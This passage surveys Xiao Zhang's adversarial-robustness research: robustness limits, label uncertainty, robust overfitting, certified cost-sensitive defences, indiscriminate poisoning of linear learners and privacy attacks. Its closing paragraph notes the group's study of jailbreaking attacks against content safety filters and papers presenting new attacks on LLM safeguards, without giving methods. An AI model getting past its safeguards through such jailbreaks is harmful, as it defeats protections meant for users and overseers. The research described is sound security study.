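The 82% limit does not apply directly to these models, because they make fewer ordinary errors. The RobustBench leader has a clean error of 6.3%, and the estimates with labels are for clean errors of 5% and 8%. If the leader's errors are as uncertain as those of the older models, its limit should be between 82% and 91%, which leaves a gap of 8 to 17 points.

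The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether bigger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. From many adversarial training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With N parameters and D generated training images of perfect quality, it is

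$$L = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} + E,$$

where A, B, a, b and E are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish but E remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends far beyond anything they could check.

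They then tested whether people could do better. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The attacks targeted the network, so this figure measures how often the right answer was still visible rather than how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

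Bartoldson and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. On 39% of these, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like a different class. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

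This supports the idea that unclear labels account for part of the measured vulnerability, but Zhang and Evans measured disagreement about the original images, while here the attack created the confusion. The result also undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true label. If an attack really turns an image of a horse into one of a dog, the leaderboard counts the correct answer, "dog", as a failure. All three people worked on the project, so 727 is a rough count. But removing those images raises the network's score by less than six points, and the network still fails on a fifth of the valid ones.

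### The thesis

Zhang submitted his doctoral thesis, *From Characterizing Intrinsic Robustness to Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, in July 2022. It combines the work on concentration and label uncertainty with a separate way of measuring robustness, which concerns the features a classifier uses.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, had introduced this measure. A neural network can be split into a representation g, which turns an input into a list of features, and a final classifier that chooses a label from those features. The mutual information I(X; g(X)) measures how much the features reveal about the input. An attacker can reduce it by moving inputs, and the representation vulnerability is the largest possible loss:

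$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'}\left[\,I(X; g(X)) - I(X'; g(X'))\,\right],$$

where X′ ranges over all the input distributions that an attacker can produce by moving each input at most ε. If k classes are equally common, every classifier that uses these features has an adversarial risk of at least

$$1 - \frac{I(X; g(X)) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) + \log 2}{\log k}.$$

For example, if there are ten classes and an attacker can reduce the information to one bit, the risk is at least 1 − 2/3.32, or about 40%, however good the final classifier is. Keeping more information does not guarantee a low risk, because features can hold plenty of information about an image but not what is needed to identify its class.

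Zhu and colleagues turned the measure into a label-free training method that maximises the information left after the worst attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with less vulnerable representations tended to be more robust. Zhang ended the thesis by arguing that researchers should rethink what they require of a robust classifier, and that a different goal might avoid some of the intrinsic limits.

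## Since 2022: the research group at CISPA

Trained classifiers are still much less robust than the estimated limits allow, and neither concentration nor label uncertainty explains the whole gap. At CISPA, Zhang moved from studying these limits to studying why training falls short of them. His group has also worked on defences with provable guarantees and on attacks that tamper with training data.

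### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train a neural network for as long as is practical, because extra training rarely hurts its accuracy on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, extra training seriously harms robust accuracy on test images. That accuracy jumps after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network's parameters. It then declines for the rest of the run, even though the loss on the training images keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues saw it on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. None of the usual remedies for overfitting that they tried did much better on its own than early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch.

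Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the best and last networks from a training run. The last network correctly labeled most of the adversarial examples generated from its training images, but did much worse on those generated from test images. This gap was much smaller for the best network. The researchers suspected that the last network had become overconfident, so that the examples it generated during training were no longer ambiguous enough to prepare it for those used in testing.

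To measure this they defined adversarial certainty. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Adversarial certainty is the variance of these scores on an adversarial example, averaged over a set S of images:

$$\mathrm{AC}_\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{Var}\left(F(x')\right),$$

where x′ is the adversarial example that an attack on f produces from x, and F(x′) is its list of logits. With three classes, logits of 9, 0 and 0 have a variance of 18, while logits of 4, 3 and 2 have a variance of only 0.67. Both lists give the same prediction.

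Each update in their training method has two parts. The first moves the parameters in the direction that lowers adversarial certainty. The second generates adversarial examples from the adjusted network and takes an ordinary adversarial training step on them. The table shows two networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
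|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 45.71% | 39.66% |
| PreActResNet-18 | With reduced certainty | 48.20% | 42.78% |
| WideResNet-34 | Adversarial training | 51.94% | 45.84% |
| WideResNet-34 | With reduced certainty | 53.33% | 49.75% |

The method helped at every stage, and on the smaller network it also raised clean accuracy by about one to two points. It was less effective against overfitting. The drop from the best epoch to the last shrank only from 6.1 points to 5.4 on the smaller network, though from 6.1 to 3.6 on the larger one. For both networks, stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right epoch still beat running the new method to the end, so the method is best used with early stopping.

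It is harder to say whether overconfidence causes the decline. Zhang and colleagues proved a link only for a simple linear classifier on artificial data, after a single update. In an experiment, they took an overfitted network and trained it for one more epoch, using larger and larger steps to reduce certainty. Robust accuracy rose until the step size reached 1.3 and then fell, although certainty kept dropping. They also found that two existing remedies for robust overfitting lower adversarial certainty, although neither was designed to. That fits their hypothesis, but it is also consistent with low certainty being a by-product of whatever makes a network robust.

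### Training as a dynamical system

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, looked for a mechanism in the training process itself. Each update uses a small random batch of images, so repeated runs end with different parameters. They treated the parameters at each moment as a probability distribution and worked out how its mean and spread change. The update rule is

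$$v_{t+1} = \kappa v_t + \nabla \hat{L}(w_t) + \xi_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}.$$

Here w is the list of parameters, L̂ the adversarial loss on the training set, ξ the noise from the random batch and η the learning rate. The momentum κ sets how much of the previous step carries over.

They put this distribution into a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits the average loss on new data. The limit is the average loss on the training data, plus a penalty for how far the distribution has moved from one chosen before seeing any data, plus terms that depend on the sample size and the confidence level. Around any point, they approximated the loss as a bowl. Parameters scattered around the bottom of a bowl have a higher average loss than the bottom itself, and the excess grows with the steepness of the bowl and the width of the scatter. This excess is the curvature-weighted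 variance,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and σᵢ² is the variance of the parameters in that direction. Once the scatter has settled at a fixed learning rate, each product is

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta\,\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\right)},$$

where γᵢ is the variance of the batch noise.

This explains the jump in robust accuracy. When the learning rate drops by a factor of ten, the curvature and the noise hardly change at first, but the scatter soon contracts and the variance term falls about tenfold. The penalty for a narrower distribution rises only logarithmically, so the bound on the loss falls.

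The same cut in the learning rate also causes the decline, because it lets the network move into regions where the loss curves more sharply. Training is stable only where the curvature is below 2(1 + κ)/η, where η is the learning rate and κ is the momentum. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this ceiling is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Xu and Zhang also proved that adversarial loss can become very low only where some curvatures are large. As training moves the network into such regions, the curvature and the noise increase, and the variance term rises again.

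They checked this on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Between the two cuts, the largest curvatures grew fourfold, the noise variance doubled, and the variance term and robust test error rose together. In ordinary training, which doesn't have this problem, curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second cut.

The fit is imperfect. In the settled formula, sharper curvature also narrows the scatter, so the two effects mostly cancel unless the curvature is near its ceiling. Well below that, most of the increase would have to come from the noise. The variance term also fell sharply after the second cut, yet robust test accuracy ended up lower still, so a small variance term is evidently not enough for good robust accuracy.

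The analysis also assumes that the distributions before and after training are Gaussian, that the loss is close to quadratic wherever the parameters are likely to be, and that the learning rate, curvature and noise stay constant over short stretches of training. It further assumes that the curvature and noise line up along the same directions, which Xu and Zhang found was largely true of the sharpest ones. Their measurements cover at most the 20 sharpest directions of a network with millions of parameters and leave out some terms of the bound. The measurements help explain when robust accuracy rises and falls, but they don't give a numerical upper limit on the error.

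The theory suggests a way to improve adversarial weight perturbation, an existing remedy that trains a network to keep its loss low even when its parameters shift slightly. In the experiments, the method kept curvature and noise low and reduced overfitting, but it left the training loss high. Xu and Zhang suspect that it also suppresses curvature the network needs for robustness, and they propose a more selective penalty as future work.

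### Certified defences for costly mistakes

A certified defence proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction for a given input, whereas a network's measured robust accuracy may fall under a stronger attack. Zhang had worked on such defences in Virginia. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) cited the concentration theorem as a reason not to demand protection against every mistake. Labelling a malicious program as harmless, for example, does more damage than the reverse. They recorded the cost of each kind of mistake in a matrix and trained networks to be certifiably robust against the costly ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the costly errors they could not rule out, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. The certificates came from a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of the network's possible outputs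 with a larger set that is easier to analyse. This method was practical only for fairly small networks.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in its standard form in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the top label has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability q. By an argument in which half spaces are again the worst case, an ℓ2 change of length r can lower the first probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and raise the second to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The top label therefore cannot change within a distance of

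$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right].$$

Xin and colleagues replaced q with the probability of the most likely costly mistake. Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct label has probability 0.70, a harmless wrong label has 0.25 and the only costly one has 0.02. The standard certificate extends to a distance of 0.30, but the certificate against the costly mistake extends to 0.64. They also designed a training method that increases these distances, with different targets for the sensitive classes and the rest.

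They tested the method with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, when every mistake on one chosen class was treated as serious, it certified 54.8% of that class, while the best general-purpose method certified 27.3%. Most of this gain came from using information about which class mattered during training, since an older method with extra weight on that class reached 53.5%. The new method had a clearer advantage when only mistaking one particular class for one other was treated as serious. It then certified 92.4%, compared with 80.4% for the best reweighted method and 58.0% for the best general-purpose one. At a smaller budget, it certified about as many images as the 2018 method (93.5% against 92.4%), but its overall accuracy was higher (80.9% against 61.2%).

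The most realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of skin-lesion images, and weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the opposite mistake. The share of sensitive images with a certificate was 34.4%, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. But even without an attack, the classifier recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, far too few for medical use.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raised a more general objection to certificates in *Position*. A certificate gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for its wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem in their papers by counting only correct predictions, since they know the true labels of their test images. A doctor using the skin-lesion classifier would not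 know the true labels, and a malignant lesion that it confidently labelled benign could also have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues added that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where to search, and that those based on ℓp distance usually don't cover changes such as rotation. The guarantees that Xin and colleagues prove are still valid, but they cover only part of what security requires.

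### Poisoned training data

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked whether some data are inherently hard to attack during training. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker adds a small number of crafted examples to the training set to raise the classifier's overall error. They ran the strongest known attacks against linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, on several standard tasks, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks usually did about equally well on any one task, but the damage varied greatly between tasks.

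To find out why, they worked out the best attack on a simple case, two Gaussian classes on a line. This attack puts all the poisoned data at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. With enough influence, it reverses the classifier, so the classifier gets most inputs wrong. Otherwise, the attack only shifts the boundary. It typically does less damage when the classes are far apart relative to their spread, and when the permitted range is short.

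For other distributions, they proved an upper limit on the damage. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total loss cannot exceed that of the clean classifier h_c on the same mixture. This gives

$$\mathrm{Risk}(h_p) \le L(h_c) + \epsilon\,\ell(\mathrm{Size}),$$

where h_p is the poisoned classifier, L(h_c) is the clean classifier's loss on clean data, ε is now the proportion of poison, and ℓ(Size) is a loss that grows with the width of the permitted range, measured across the clean boundary. The concentration theorem guarantees an attacker a minimum of success, but this bound guarantees the defender a maximum of harm.

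The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. The last two columns show the distance between the classes, divided by their spread in one column and by the width of the permitted range in the other.

| Task | Error before poisoning | Increase in points | Distance / spread | Distance / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
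| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog or fish images) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The two ratios predict vulnerability much better than the original error does. Removing borderline emails from the Enron data cut the error to 0.2%, but the filter was just as easy to poison. The evidence is mainly a correlation across seven tasks, two of which use versions of the same data. The ratios also cannot predict the exact increase in error.

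They do suggest defences. Discarding extreme training points shortened the permitted range on Enron, but poisoning still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. Better features worked well in a test on CIFAR-10 trucks and ships. As the network supplying them improved, the classes moved further apart and poisoning did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 for each ratio.

### Other work

Some of the group's other projects reduce the computation that existing defences need. Many of the most robust classifiers are trained on huge numbers of extra images labelled by another network. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, kept mainly the extra images near the boundary between classes. They reached almost the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data, and training took a third to a quarter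 of the time. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, cleaned images before passing them to models that handle both pictures and text. Their method adds noise to each image only until the model's internal summary of it stops changing much, then removes the noise with an image generator.

Two projects concern privacy. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) studied membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They showed that for models trained in the usual way, with random batches, the best possible test needs the model's parameters as well as its outputs. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) deals with software that alters photographs to protect people from facial recognition. Existing protection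 fails against a tracker that keeps adding newly recognised photographs to its database, so the paper proposes making the protected photographs more varied. According to its coauthor Minxing Zhang, the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS 2025, a leading computer security conference.

The group has also begun studying language models. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) evaluates how well current filters stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. CISPA lists several other papers by the group that present new attacks on these safeguards.
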